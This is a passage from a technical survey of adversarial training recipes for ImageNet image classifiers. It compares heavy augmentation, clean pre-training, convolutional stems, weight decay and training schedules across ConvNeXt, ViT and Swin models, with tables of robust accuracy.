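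This is good evidence that weak training attacks and low robust accuracy are correlated, but it does not establish which causes the other. An attack with few steps may work well on a network because that network is already robust and its loss changes smoothly with pixel values. The light recipe in this comparison also included strong weight decay, so the measurement does not isolate the effect of augmentation. Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked unaugmented validation images, whereas the training attack acts on augmented ones. A more decisive experiment would train XCiT-S12 with heavy augmentation and more attack steps. If weak attacks are the problem, most of the gap should disappear.

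### Short schedules, one-step attacks and random weights

Other groups' models come close to this missing experiment. EasyRobust, a public software library, includes a ViT-S, a network of the same design and size as DeiT-S. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, its developers trained it with the heavy recipe. Singh and colleagues measured its robust accuracy at 39.24%, against 37.88% for the DeiT-S trained with the light recipe, so heavy augmentation evidently did not prevent a competitive result. But the comparison is not controlled, because the EasyRobust model had more training. Singh and colleagues list it as trained for 90 epochs with three attack steps, which amounts to 360 passes per image. Debenedetti and colleagues give 300 epochs, which would amount to 1,200 passes with the same number of steps. The light recipe used 220.

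Results from a larger transformer are consistent with this. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, trained a ViT-B with 86 million weights from random initialisation, using a two-step attack. Singh and colleagues report that this model used heavy augmentation for 300 epochs, or 900 passes per image, and reached a robust accuracy of 53.50%, well above the 47.60% of XCiT-L12, the largest model trained with the light recipe. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal also tried one-step attacks in a related method that trains one network on both clean and attacked images, but the resulting network had no robustness.

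The ViT-B may have succeeded because of its size, the longer schedule, the extra attack step or a combination of these. Singh and colleagues credit its size and the longer schedule, and add that a long schedule allows the learning rate to rise more slowly at the start. Whatever the cause, training from random weights with heavy augmentation can succeed.

The experiments of Debenedetti and colleagues were less favourable to heavy augmentation in all these respects. They took the heavy augmentation from the standard DeiT recipe, which runs for 300 epochs in ordinary training, but trained for only 110. Augmentation generally needs a long schedule to help, as Zhang and colleagues had found with MixUp. Their early stopping may also have put heavy augmentation at a disadvantage, because they kept the epoch with the highest accuracy under FGSM, a one-step attack, which was a poor measure of real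 robustness for the heavily augmented XCiT-S12. They also did not test whether weight averaging changes the effect of augmentation, as it had for CutMix on CIFAR-10.

The number of attack steps cannot explain everything, however. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem and heavy augmentation for only 50 epochs, and switching from two attack steps to one lowered its robust accuracy by 1.1 points, from 47.5% to 46.4%. Their network started from clean pre-trained weights, which made heavy augmentation workable even on a short schedule.

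## Heavy augmentation from pre-trained weights on ImageNet

When adversarial training on ImageNet started from random weights, heavy augmentation made some networks collapse and left others less robust than light augmentation did. Singh and colleagues instead started from ordinary classifiers already trained on ImageNet, then trained them adversarially with heavy augmentation from the first epoch. Their ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem reached 49.5% robust accuracy, five points more than the plain ConvNeXt-T trained with the light recipe. However, the case for heavy augmentation is much stronger for ConvNeXt than for vision transformers, and some of the gain may come from more training.

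### The recipe

Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments on ConvNeXt-T, ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, three small networks with 22 to 29 million weights. Like a ViT, the isotropic network cuts the image into 16×16 patches and keeps the same resolution throughout, but it uses convolutions instead of attention.

1. Start from public weights of a classifier that had ordinary training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.
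2. If the network has a ConvStem, for which no public weights existed, give the stem random weights, copy the rest, and continue ordinary training for 100 epochs.
3. Switch to adversarial training with ε = 4/255 and two steps of APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD.
4. Augment the images with random cropping, RandAugment (two operations at magnitude 9, with a probability of 0.5), MixUp, CutMix and, with a probability of 0.25, Random Erasing.
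5. Raise the learning rate to 0.001 over the first 10 epochs, then lower it smoothly until epoch 50. For the longer schedule, raise it over 20 epochs and train for 300.

The optimiser is AdamW with a weight decay of 0.05. The recipe also includes label smoothing and weight averaging, but neither made much difference. With label smoothing of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem had a robust accuracy of 47.4%, 47.5% and 47.3%, respectively. Singh and colleagues report little or no effect from weight averaging, without giving figures. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, CutMix helped only when combined with weight averaging. The smooth learning-rate schedule may explain the difference, since the weights barely change in the last epochs, leaving little variation to average out.

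The choice of attack mattered more. Training a plain ConvNeXt-T with two steps of ordinary PGD instead of APGD lowered robust accuracy from 46.5% to 45.4%, though it raised clean accuracy from 71.0% to 72.8%.

### The convolutional stem

A ViT normally turns each 16×16 patch into a vector in a single step, independently of neighbouring patches. The ConvStem replaces this step with four 3×3 convolutions with overlapping windows. Each convolution moves two pixels at a time, which halves the height and width of its input, so the four together give the same sixteenfold reduction in each dimension. ConvNeXt starts from 4×4 patches, so its stem needs only two convolutions. The ConvStem adds 8.1% to the computation of a ViT-S and 2.9% to that of a ConvNeXt-T.

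With random starting weights and no augmentation except cropping, the ConvStem raised ViT-S's robust accuracy from 31.8% to 34.4% and ConvNeXt-T's from 37.1% to 37.6%. With pre-trained weights and heavy augmentation, the ConvStem raised it by 4.8 points for ViT-S and 1.0 point for ConvNeXt-T.

The networks with a ConvStem also had 100 more epochs of ordinary training, which could explain some of their gains. Singh and colleagues trained versions without those epochs, starting adversarial training with a random stem. ViT-S still reached 43.3%, compared with 39.2% without the stem and 44.0% with both the stem and the extra epochs, so the stem caused most of its gain. ConvNeXt-T reached only 46.2%, compared with 46.5% without the stem, so the one-point gain it showed with the extra epochs may come entirely from that training.

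### What each ingredient added

The main experiment makes its changes one at a time, always in the same order, and each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. The first three rows are for 50 epochs of adversarial training. The figures are robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | ViT-S with ConvStem | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S |
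|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, random cropping | 37.6% | 34.4% | 37.1% | 31.8% | 31.7% |
| Clean pre-trained weights | 42.2% | 44.3% | 41.6% | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Heavy augmentation | 47.5% | 44.0% | 46.5% | 39.2% | 38.5% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 49.5% | 48.1% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 44.2% |

The ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem gained 11.9 points of robust accuracy in total: 4.6 from the starting weights, 5.3 from heavy augmentation and 2.0 from the longer schedule. The ViT-S with a ConvStem gained 13.7 points, but 9.9 of them came from the starting weights and 4.1 from the longer schedule. After 50 epochs, heavy augmentation had lowered its robust accuracy by a negligible 0.3 points and its clean accuracy by 1.3 points, from 71.2% to 69.9%. The plain ViT-S and the isotropic ConvNeXt show the same pattern.

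The isotropic ConvNeXt uses convolutions but, like the ViT, gained nothing from heavy augmentation, so attention is unlikely to explain why augmentation failed to help the ViT. Both networks work on coarse 16×16 patches at a single resolution. Singh and colleagues note that such networks are harder to train and suggest that they need a longer schedule before heavy augmentation helps.

The large gains from clean pre-training depend partly on a weak baseline. Debenedetti and colleagues also started from random weights, but their light recipe used more epochs, mirroring, colour jitter, stronger weight decay and a gradual increase in ε. It gave 37.9% for DeiT-S, which has the same design as ViT-S, and 44.4% for ConvNeXt-T, respectively six and seven points above the first row of the table. Clean pre-training with random cropping was only 1.2 points better than the light recipe for ViT-S and almost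 three points worse for ConvNeXt-T.

In an independent test, Xu, Yu and colleagues (*MIMIR*, 2023) also found a smaller gain. They trained a ViT-S for 100 epochs with a one-step attack and reached 31.4% from random weights and 33.7% from clean pre-trained ones, a gain of 2.3 points compared with 7.3 for the plain ViT-S in the table. Several settings differed, including the attack, the number of epochs and the augmentation, so the comparison does not show which of them reduced the gain.

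### Basic, light and heavy augmentation

The 5.3-point gain for ConvNeXt is measured against random cropping alone, a weaker baseline than the light recipe, which also included mirroring and colour jitter. Singh and colleagues also tested the light recipe's augmentations, under the name "3-Aug". All the networks in the next table have a ConvStem, started from clean pre-trained weights and were trained for 50 epochs.

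| Augmentation | ConvNeXt-T, clean | ConvNeXt-T, robust | ViT-S, clean | ViT-S, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (cropping) | 69.1% | 42.2% | 71.2% | 44.3% |
| 3-Aug (cropping, mirroring, colour jitter) | 71.2% | 45.3% | 70.1% | 43.6% |
| Heavy | 69.1% | 47.5% | 69.9% | 44.0% |

For ConvNeXt-T, mirroring and colour jitter accounted for 3.1 of the 5.3 points gained in robust accuracy. Heavy augmentation added the other 2.2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points. For ViT-S, the robust accuracies of all three augmentation sets were within 0.7 points of one another, and random cropping alone gave the highest robust and clean accuracy.

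These results contradict the earlier finding that heavy augmentation is harmful, but they do not show that it is very useful. Debenedetti and colleagues had found that switching from heavy to light augmentation raised robust accuracy by 3.84 points on ImageNet-100 and by more on full ImageNet. With pre-trained weights, the choice hardly affected a ViT, and heavy augmentation raised a ConvNeXt's robust accuracy by about two points. Singh and colleagues did not test the heavy methods separately, so one or two of them may provide the whole benefit. Their MixUp setting, α = 0.8, is also well above the range of 0.1 to 0.4 that worked best in the original ImageNet experiments with MixUp.

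### Attacks outside the training budget

All the networks were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, which limit the change to each pixel value. Singh and colleagues also tested them against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 attack limited the overall length of the perturbation to 2, and the ℓ1 attack limited the sum of all the changes to 75. An ℓ1 attack could concentrate its changes by moving 75 of the image's 150,528 values from one extreme to the other, whereas the training attack never changes any value by more than 0.016.

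| Network and attack | Random weights | Clean pre-trained | Heavy augmentation | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, ℓ2 | 28.9% | 42.4% | 38.1% | 38.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem, ℓ2 | 40.2% | 42.4% | 47.8% | 48.4% |
| ViT-S, ℓ2 | 35.5% | 34.5% | 37.3% | 37.5% |
| ViT-S with ConvStem, ℓ2 | 39.2% | 47.1% | 47.1% | 50.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T, ℓ1 | 8.8% | 18.9% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem, ℓ1 | 18.6% | 19.7% | 24.6% | 24.5% |
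| ViT-S, ℓ1 | 15.1% | 12.6% | 16.2% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S with ConvStem, ℓ1 | 20.4% | 23.2% | 25.9% | 26.7% |

Heavy augmentation made the plain ConvNeXt-T 4.9 points more robust to ℓ∞ attacks, which it was trained against, but about four points less robust to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. With a ConvStem, the same augmentation improved robustness to all three by about five points. The final ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem is only 0.9 points more robust to ℓ∞ attacks than the one without, but ten points more robust to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, so the usual ℓ∞ benchmark doesn't show most of the stem's benefit.

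Heavy augmentation raised the ViT's ℓ1 robustness by 3.6 points without a ConvStem and by 2.7 points with one, but did not change its ℓ∞ robustness.

Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem has this effect, though the size of its filters seems to matter. When they reduced the first filter of ConvNeXt's stem from 7×7 to 5×5 and then to 3×3, ℓ2 robustness rose from 38.8% to 44.2% and 47.8%, while ℓ∞ robustness fell slightly. The stem started from random weights in those runs. When the whole network first went through ordinary training, the 5×5 and 3×3 versions performed almost equally well. The stem also mattered less in InternImage, which has one by default. Replacing it with separate patches lowered ℓ2 robustness by 1.3 points and ℓ1 robustness by 1.4, and left ℓ∞ robustness at 47.0%.

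### Where the starting weights come from

Singh and colleagues found no consistent further benefit from starting with weights pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, although pre-training on it usually improves accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. After 50 epochs, robust accuracy was 0.2 points higher with these weights for ConvNeXt-T and 0.4 points lower for the larger ViT-B. After 300 epochs, it was 0.3 points lower for ConvNeXt-T.

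*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) later found larger differences when it ranked pre-trained networks by their combined scores after robust fine-tuning. With the TRADES loss, a ConvNeXt-B pre-trained on the larger collection came first with a total score of 19.8, and one pre-trained on ordinary ImageNet came tenth with 16.4. A third ConvNeXt-B, pre-trained on the larger collection and then on ordinary ImageNet, came fifth, but its score of 17.0 was much closer to that of the tenth-placed network. The weights Singh and colleagues tested had gone through the same two stages, and the second stage may have removed most of the advantage. The target task probably matters too, since broad pre-training adds less when adversarial training already uses 1.3 million images.

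Nearly all the public weights came from ordinary training with heavy augmentation, which also complicates the case for heavy augmentation. When Singh and colleagues compared basic with heavy augmentation, the networks had already learned from heavily augmented images. This could favour heavy augmentation, because the images were familiar, or basic augmentation, because the networks may already have learned what heavy augmentation would add. A fair test would start from two sets of clean weights, one trained with each kind of augmentation, and run adversarial training from each set with both kinds.

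ViT-M, which has 39 million weights, started from a classifier trained with only three simple augmentations. After 50 epochs of adversarial training with heavy augmentation, it reached 47.2%, between the 39.2% of the plain ViT-S and the 50.0% of the plain ViT-B. The starting network therefore does not seem to need prior training with heavy augmentation to avoid collapse, though this one result is only a partial check.

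### Weight decay

Raising weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5 added three points of robust accuracy in the light recipe but was very harmful in Singh and colleagues' recipe.

| Weight decay | ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | ViT-S with ConvStem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 47.2% | 44.0% |
| 0.05 | 47.5% | 44.0% |
| 0.5 | 27.5% | 37.2% |

One possible reason is that strong weight decay erases the pre-trained weights. AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηw at each step, where η is the learning rate and w is the weight decay. Fifty epochs take roughly 46,000 steps at an average learning rate of 0.0005, so the share of the original weights that survives is about

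e^(−46,000 × 0.0005 × w) = e^(−23w)

By this calculation, about 32% of the original weights remains for w = 0.05 and 0.001% for w = 0.5. The long schedule is a problem for this explanation, because the networks trained for 300 epochs at w = 0.05 were the best of all, though only about 0.1% of their original weights remains. How fast the original weights are lost may matter more than how much is lost in the end, because the network needs time to replace them.

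The other explanation is too much regularisation. Strong weight decay helped with light augmentation and hurt with heavy augmentation, as one would expect if the two partly substitute for each other. The limit must depend on the network and the schedule, though, because Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal trained a very robust ViT-B using heavy augmentation and a weight decay of 0.3. Neither group tested strong weight decay with light augmentation from pre-trained weights, a test that would help distinguish the two explanations.

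### Larger networks, budgets and images

The recipe also worked on larger networks. With a ConvStem and 50 epochs, ConvNeXt-S reached 52.4% and ConvNeXt-B 54.4%, while ViT-M reached 48.8% and ViT-B 52.6%. After 250 epochs, ConvNeXt-B reached 56.1% and ViT-B 54.7%. ViT-B was still better against attacks not used in training, with 56.3% under ℓ2 and 32.1% under ℓ1, compared with 49.1% and 23.3% for ConvNeXt-B.

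Training with three attack steps instead of two improved the ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem by 0.7 points, to 50.2%, and ConvNeXt-B by 0.1 points. Two steps therefore seem enough for ConvNeXt.

Singh and colleagues then trained the finished models for 25 more epochs at a larger budget, ε = 8/255. At that budget, the ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem had a robust accuracy of 29.6%, and ConvNeXt-B had 33.2%. The light recipe had given 25.0% for XCiT-S12 and 28.7% for XCiT-L12 after 110 epochs at 8/255 from random weights. Part of this difference arises because the ConvNeXts were already more robust at 4/255.

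Enlarging the test images, without further training, also raised robust accuracy. ConvNeXt-B improved from 56.1% at 224×224 pixels to 57.3% at 256×256, and the ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem gained 1.3 points at 288×288. This is surprising, because a larger image gives the attacker more pixel values to change. At a budget of 4/255, the better view of the object evidently helped the classifier more than the extra pixels helped the attacker. At 8/255, ConvNeXt-B gained only 0.6 points at 256×256 and lost 0.6 at 288×288.

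### Training cost

Singh and colleagues measured training compute in passes per image and concluded that their recipe used less compute than the light recipe and worked better. They counted only the passes in adversarial training. The last column of the table adds 300 passes for the public weights, assuming the usual 300 epochs of ordinary training, and another 100 for networks with a ConvStem.

| Model | Epochs | Attack steps | Robust accuracy | Adversarial passes | All passes |
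|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, light recipe | 110 | 1 | 44.4% | 220 | 220 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 50 | 2 | 46.5% | 150 | 450 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 50 | 1 | 46.4% | 100 | 500 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 50 | 2 | 47.5% | 150 | 550 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 300 | 2 | 49.5% | 900 | 1,300 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 300 | 3 | 50.2% | 1,200 | 1,600 |

For someone who downloads the pre-trained weights, the plain ConvNeXt-T takes about a third less computation than the light recipe and is 2.1 points more robust. With the clean pre-training included, it takes twice as much. That total is the fairer figure for deciding whether clean pre-training uses computation better than a longer adversarial run.

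Some of the gain from pre-training could come from more training of any kind, because the pre-trained network had 450 passes in all and the network with random weights had 150. The experiments lack a proper control, which would give the network with random weights 150 epochs of two-step adversarial training, for a total of 450 passes.

The long schedule also takes a lot of computation to gain two points. The ConvNeXt-S with a ConvStem needs about 1.9 times as much computation per pass as the ConvNeXt-T, so its 50 epochs take as much computation as about 290 passes of the smaller network. It reached 52.4%, almost three points more than the ConvNeXt-T after 900 passes. If the larger network is practical to run at test time, training it briefly works better than training the smaller one for longer.

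### Heavy augmentation from random weights

Singh and colleagues argue that clean pre-training makes heavy augmentation usable. Their ConvNeXt failed to train from random weights with heavy augmentation, and so did that of Debenedetti and colleagues. A pre-trained network already recognises objects, so it starts with a low loss on unaltered images, which should help in the first epochs, when collapse usually happens.

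The ViT-B of Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, which had no pre-training of any kind, shows that this claim does not hold in general. It was trained with the same RandAugment settings that Singh and colleagues used, plus MixUp and CutMix but not Random Erasing. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal also used label smoothing, a weight decay of 0.3 and stochastic depth, which skips layers at random during training. Despite this regularisation, the network reached a clean accuracy of 76.9% and a robust accuracy of 54.15% under AutoAttack combined with MultiTargeted. Singh and colleagues list it at 76.6% and 53.50%, probably because they used a different set of test images.

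Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal concluded that large models still benefit from strong augmentation in adversarial training. Their experiment shows that heavy augmentation can work from random weights, but not that it works better than light augmentation, because they did not train a ViT-B with light augmentation. They instead compared their result with the 47.60% of XCiT-L12, which has a different architecture and was trained with a one-step attack and about a quarter as many passes.

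Their result also raises doubts about how much clean pre-training contributes when the schedule is long. Singh and colleagues trained a ViT-B with a ConvStem for 250 epochs from pre-trained weights and reached 54.7%, 1.2 points more than their figure for the network trained from scratch. The ConvStem alone improved a ViT-B by 2.6 points at 50 epochs, so it could account for the whole difference. Pre-training is clearly valuable on a short schedule, since the pre-trained plain ViT-B reached 50.0% after 50 epochs, or 150 adversarial passes, whereas the network trained from scratch was trained for 900.

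A direct comparison would need a plain ViT-B that starts from clean weights and trains for 300 epochs. Xu and colleagues list such a model, trained with Singh and colleagues' recipe, at 50.3% robust accuracy, three points below the network trained from scratch. But this entry may describe a shorter run. Singh and colleagues report no such 300-epoch run in their paper, and the figure is only 0.3 points above their 50-epoch result, whereas every network they trained for longer gained about two points or more.

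### The strength of the training attack

Singh and colleagues also trained against a stronger attack than the light recipe's one-step attack, which had been especially weak against an XCiT-S12 trained with heavy augmentation. The stronger attack might explain why heavy augmentation was no longer harmful.

For the ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem, however, the second attack step was worth only 1.1 points. For vision transformers, the attack seems to matter much more. Xu and colleagues trained a ViT-S for 100 epochs with RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix. It started from weights produced by their own method, in which the network learns to reconstruct partly hidden images that an attack has altered. With the same starting weights, the robust accuracy of the final model was:

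- 37.2% with one step of PGD
- 38.2% with two steps of PGD
- 42.9% with two steps of APGD

The stronger attack raised robust accuracy by 5.7 points in total and lowered clean accuracy from 71.0% to 68.8%. Most of the gain came from replacing PGD with APGD at the same number of steps. Some of the damage that earlier work on transformers attributed to heavy augmentation may therefore have come from a weak training attack. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the series with light augmentation, so a stronger attack may help lightly augmented networks just as much.

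### What the long schedule contributes

Singh and colleagues extended only the heavily augmented runs to 300 epochs. For the ViT-S with a ConvStem, starting from clean weights, this leaves one combination untested:

| Augmentation | 50 epochs | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 44.3% | Not tested |
| Heavy | 44.0% | 48.1% |

If basic augmentation also reached 48.1% after 300 epochs, the longer schedule would account for the whole gain of 3.8 points. If it stayed at 44.3%, the gain would come from heavy augmentation, but only in long runs. Singh and colleagues favour the second explanation, saying that networks of this kind need longer training to benefit from heavy augmentation, but their results are consistent with both. There is less doubt for ConvNeXt, because heavy augmentation had already helped after 50 epochs.

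Evidence from smaller datasets makes the second reading plausible. With pad-and-crop augmentation on CIFAR-10, doubling the schedule from 200 to 400 epochs slightly lowered robust accuracy, probably because of robust overfitting. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) found that training ViT-B and Swin-B for 80 epochs instead of 40 brought no benefit and could even reduce robustness. These runs seem to have used light augmentation, since MixUp and CutMix were adopted only in later experiments and RandAugment was rejected as too difficult.

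But ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, so overfitting should begin later. Singh and colleagues describe the 2022 study as limited to CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and argue that its conclusion about longer training does not carry over to the full dataset. They found that longer training helps on ImageNet when augmentation is heavy. Xu and colleagues, also using heavy augmentation, improved their ViT-S from 42.9% to 46.1% by extending adversarial training from 100 to 300 epochs.

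Larger networks benefited less from a long schedule. Training the ViT-B with a ConvStem for 250 epochs instead of 50 added 2.1 points, about half of what the ViT-S gained from 300 epochs. Larger networks probably learn the heavily augmented images faster and have less left to gain.

Long schedules with strong augmentation remain in use for large models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses a robust ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, each trained for 300 epochs with a three-step attack, which amounts to 1,200 adversarial passes per image. All three had stronger augmentation and a longer schedule than the study's ResNet-101.

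## Adding one ingredient at a time to Swin Transformers

Singh and colleagues tested heavy augmentation as a package and started from pre-trained weights, so their results do not show which method helped or whether it would help a network trained from scratch. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, trained a Swin Transformer on ImageNet from random weights and added the ingredients one at a time. Robust accuracy rose by 6.9 points, mostly from a step they call "Mixup", which probably also included CutMix.

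### The training ablation

The study's main product is ARES-Bench, a comparison of 55 ImageNet classifiers. To find a good recipe for its robust models, Liu and colleagues ran an ablation, a series of training runs that differ in one ingredient at a time. They used Swin-S, which has nearly 50 million weights, and a three-step PGD attack with ε = 4/255. Their standard 300-epoch schedule amounts to 1,200 passes per image.

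| Ingredients | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of those below | 73.9% | 50.3% | 48.7% |
| RandAugment | 74.5% | 52.0% | 49.7% |
| RandAugment, "Mixup" | 76.4% | 56.8% | 54.9% |
| RandAugment, "Mixup", label smoothing | 76.9% | 57.9% | 55.4% |
| RandAugment, "Mixup", label smoothing, weight averaging | 76.6% | 58.4% | 55.6% |

Mixup raised accuracy by 5.2 points under AutoAttack, 4.8 under 100-step PGD and 4.7 under the one-step FGSM, so the gain does not depend on a weak test attack. It also raised clean accuracy by 1.9 points.

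The other steps are too small to interpret with confidence. Liu and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 1,000 random validation images, so the 0.2 points from weight averaging amount to two images and the 0.5 points from label smoothing to five. If two networks disagree on 100 of the 1,000 images, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about one point. RandAugment's gain is no larger than this error, while Mixup's is about five times as large.

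The fixed order also limits what the table can show. Liu and colleagues did not test Mixup without RandAugment, and they added label smoothing only after Mixup, which already softens the labels. Label smoothing might have helped more on its own.

They attribute the benefit of augmentation to reduced overfitting. This is plausible over 300 epochs, but they do not check it by comparing robust accuracy on training and test images.

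Even so, the ablation makes a comparison with weaker augmentation, which was missing for the ViT-B of Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal. RandAugment and "Mixup" together added 6.2 points to a network without pre-training. The baseline probably included some augmentation too, because the study's basic settings include colour jitter and Random Erasing, which the ablation does not list among the ingredients it varied.

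Debenedetti and colleagues also started from random weights, yet their XCiT-S12 lost more than nine points with heavy augmentation. The starting weights therefore cannot explain why the two studies disagree. Liu and colleagues used a different, larger network, more attack steps and more than five times as many passes per image.

### Whether "Mixup" included CutMix

On CIFAR-10 with weight averaging, MixUp added only about a point while CutMix added three, so it matters which one Liu and colleagues used. Their text describes only MixUp, which blends two whole images, but their training code probably applied both.

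They based their settings on the standard recipe for Swin Transformers. According to *Adan* (2022), a paper about an optimiser, that recipe combines MixUp at α = 0.8, CutMix at α = 1.0, RandAugment at magnitude 9 and Random Erasing with a probability of 0.25. Liu and colleagues give the same values for RandAugment and Random Erasing. Their code uses the timm library, according to the project's documentation, thu-ml's *Robust Training for Image Classification*. A timm tutorial, *mixup cutmix*, explains that the library can use both MixUp and CutMix in one training run.

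*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), which built its experiments on this code, provides more direct evidence. It lists a ResNet-50 configuration that it describes as the transformer recipe of Liu and colleagues, shortened to 50 epochs. The configuration applies either MixUp at 0.8 or CutMix at 1.0 to each batch, with equal probability. It sets weight decay to 0.05, whereas Liu and colleagues used none in their final recipe.

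The 5.2 points therefore probably come from alternating MixUp and CutMix, and the ablation does not show how much each contributed. Alternatively, CutMix may have been active in every run, so that the "Mixup" step only replaced half of the CutMix batches with MixUp. This is possible, since Debenedetti and colleagues had seen a gain of 2.4 points from adding MixUp to CutMix, but Liu and colleagues describe their baseline as having none of the ingredients.

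### Weight decay and weight averaging

Liu and colleagues also varied weight decay in the recipe with RandAugment, "Mixup" and label smoothing, before adding weight averaging.

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.9% | 55.4% |
| 0.01 | 77.1% | 54.7% |
| 0.05 | 76.7% | 54.4% |
| 0.1 | 76.7% | 53.7% |

Each difference alone could be due to chance, but robust accuracy fell at every step. Liu and colleagues suggest that the augmentation and the modern architecture already prevent overfitting, so weight decay only makes it harder for the network to learn.

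The result may also help explain why strong weight decay badly damaged the networks of Singh and colleagues. The Swin-S had no pre-trained weights to lose, so its decline suggests too much regularisation. The evidence is modest, since the total drop is 1.7 points and Liu and colleagues did not vary weight decay without augmentation.

Weight averaging made almost no difference, as in the experiments of Singh and colleagues, probably again because of the smooth learning-rate schedule. With a decay rate of 0.9998, the average covers roughly the last 5,000 steps, or two epochs at a batch size of 512, when the learning rate is close to its minimum.

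### ImageNet-21k, SimMIM and CLIP as starting weights

The next experiments kept the best recipe and changed the starting weights. All the pre-training used clean images. ImageNet-21k supplies 14 million labelled images. SimMIM uses no labels and trains a network to fill in hidden parts of images. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and Liu and colleagues kept only the part of CLIP that processes images.

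| Network | Starting weights | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Random | 76.6% | 60.2% | 57.3% |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-21k | 77.5% | 59.2% | 57.4% |
| Swin-B | SimMIM | 77.2% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| ViT-B | Random | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 69.0% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

Starting from ImageNet-21k weights made Swin-B train faster, but by epoch 100 it was only about as robust as a Swin-B trained from scratch. The pre-trained model's clean accuracy fell at the start of adversarial training and never fully recovered. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the model forgetting what it had learned in pre-training.

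This agrees with the earlier sign that clean pre-training matters most on short schedules. Singh and colleagues also found no consistent further benefit from ImageNet-21k. Stopping at epoch 100 would save Liu and colleagues 800 passes per image. The same computation would cover roughly 75 epochs of clean training on ImageNet-21k, which has about eleven times as many images as ImageNet. Anyone who has to pre-train the weights themselves therefore saves little or no computation.

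During training, the robust accuracy of the network pre-trained with SimMIM stayed close to that of the network trained from scratch, and Liu and colleagues concluded that SimMIM's features do not help adversarial training. The pre-trained network finished 1.4 points lower, but this is a difference of 14 images, too few to show that SimMIM does harm.

The CLIP result is much clearer, with robust accuracy falling by 6.9 points and clean accuracy by 5.7. Liu and colleagues argue that CLIP's image features depend on the text they were learned with, so the network has to rebuild them once it is separated from the text model. In their training curves, the CLIP network did seem to be starting over.

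The curves support the claim that adversarial training destroyed much of what CLIP had learned, but they don't show that text was the reason. Liu and colleagues tested no other pre-trained ViT-B, so the cause could equally be the architecture, the learning rate or the particular CLIP weights. Having to relearn what was lost also does not explain why the network ended up worse than one trained from scratch. A shorter schedule might explain this, since the study specifies 300 epochs only for networks without pre-trained weights. Useful controls would be a ViT-B with ImageNet-21k weights, a lower learning rate for CLIP, and a CLIP network that first had ordinary training on ImageNet.

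### Released models on the same images

Published robust accuracies often come from different test images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* avoided this problem by testing 17 released models on the 1,000 images that Liu and colleagues had used. It also confirmed the original results for four of Liu and colleagues' models, including Swin-L and ViT-B. The table combines the two sets of results.

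| Network | Trained by | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Liu and colleagues | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | Singh and colleagues | 73.4% | 49.5% |
| XCiT-M12 | Debenedetti and colleagues | 75.3% | 47.0% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Liu and colleagues | 77.3% | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-S with ConvStem | Singh and colleagues | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Swin-S | Liu and colleagues | 76.6% | 55.6% |
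| XCiT-L12 | Debenedetti and colleagues | 75.8% | 49.6% |
| ViT-B | Liu and colleagues | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ViT-B with ConvStem | Singh and colleagues | 76.8% | 56.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Liu and colleagues | 77.2% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | Singh and colleagues | 77.1% | 58.5% |
| Swin-B | *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* | 75.3% | 38.8% |
| Swin-B | Liu and colleagues | 76.6% | 57.3% |
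| Swin-B | Xu and colleagues | 77.6% | 57.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Liu and colleagues | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | Singh and colleagues | 78.1% | 60.5% |
| Swin-L | Liu and colleagues | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| Swin-L | Xu and colleagues | 79.0% | 61.4% |

These 1,000 images seem slightly easier than usual. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) lists ten of the same models with robust accuracies that are 1.4 points lower on average. Comparisons within the table are therefore more reliable than comparisons with figures from elsewhere.

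The training recipe can matter far more than the architecture. The three Swin-B models differ by almost 19 points in robust accuracy but only 2.3 in clean accuracy, so a weak recipe is hard to detect from clean accuracy.

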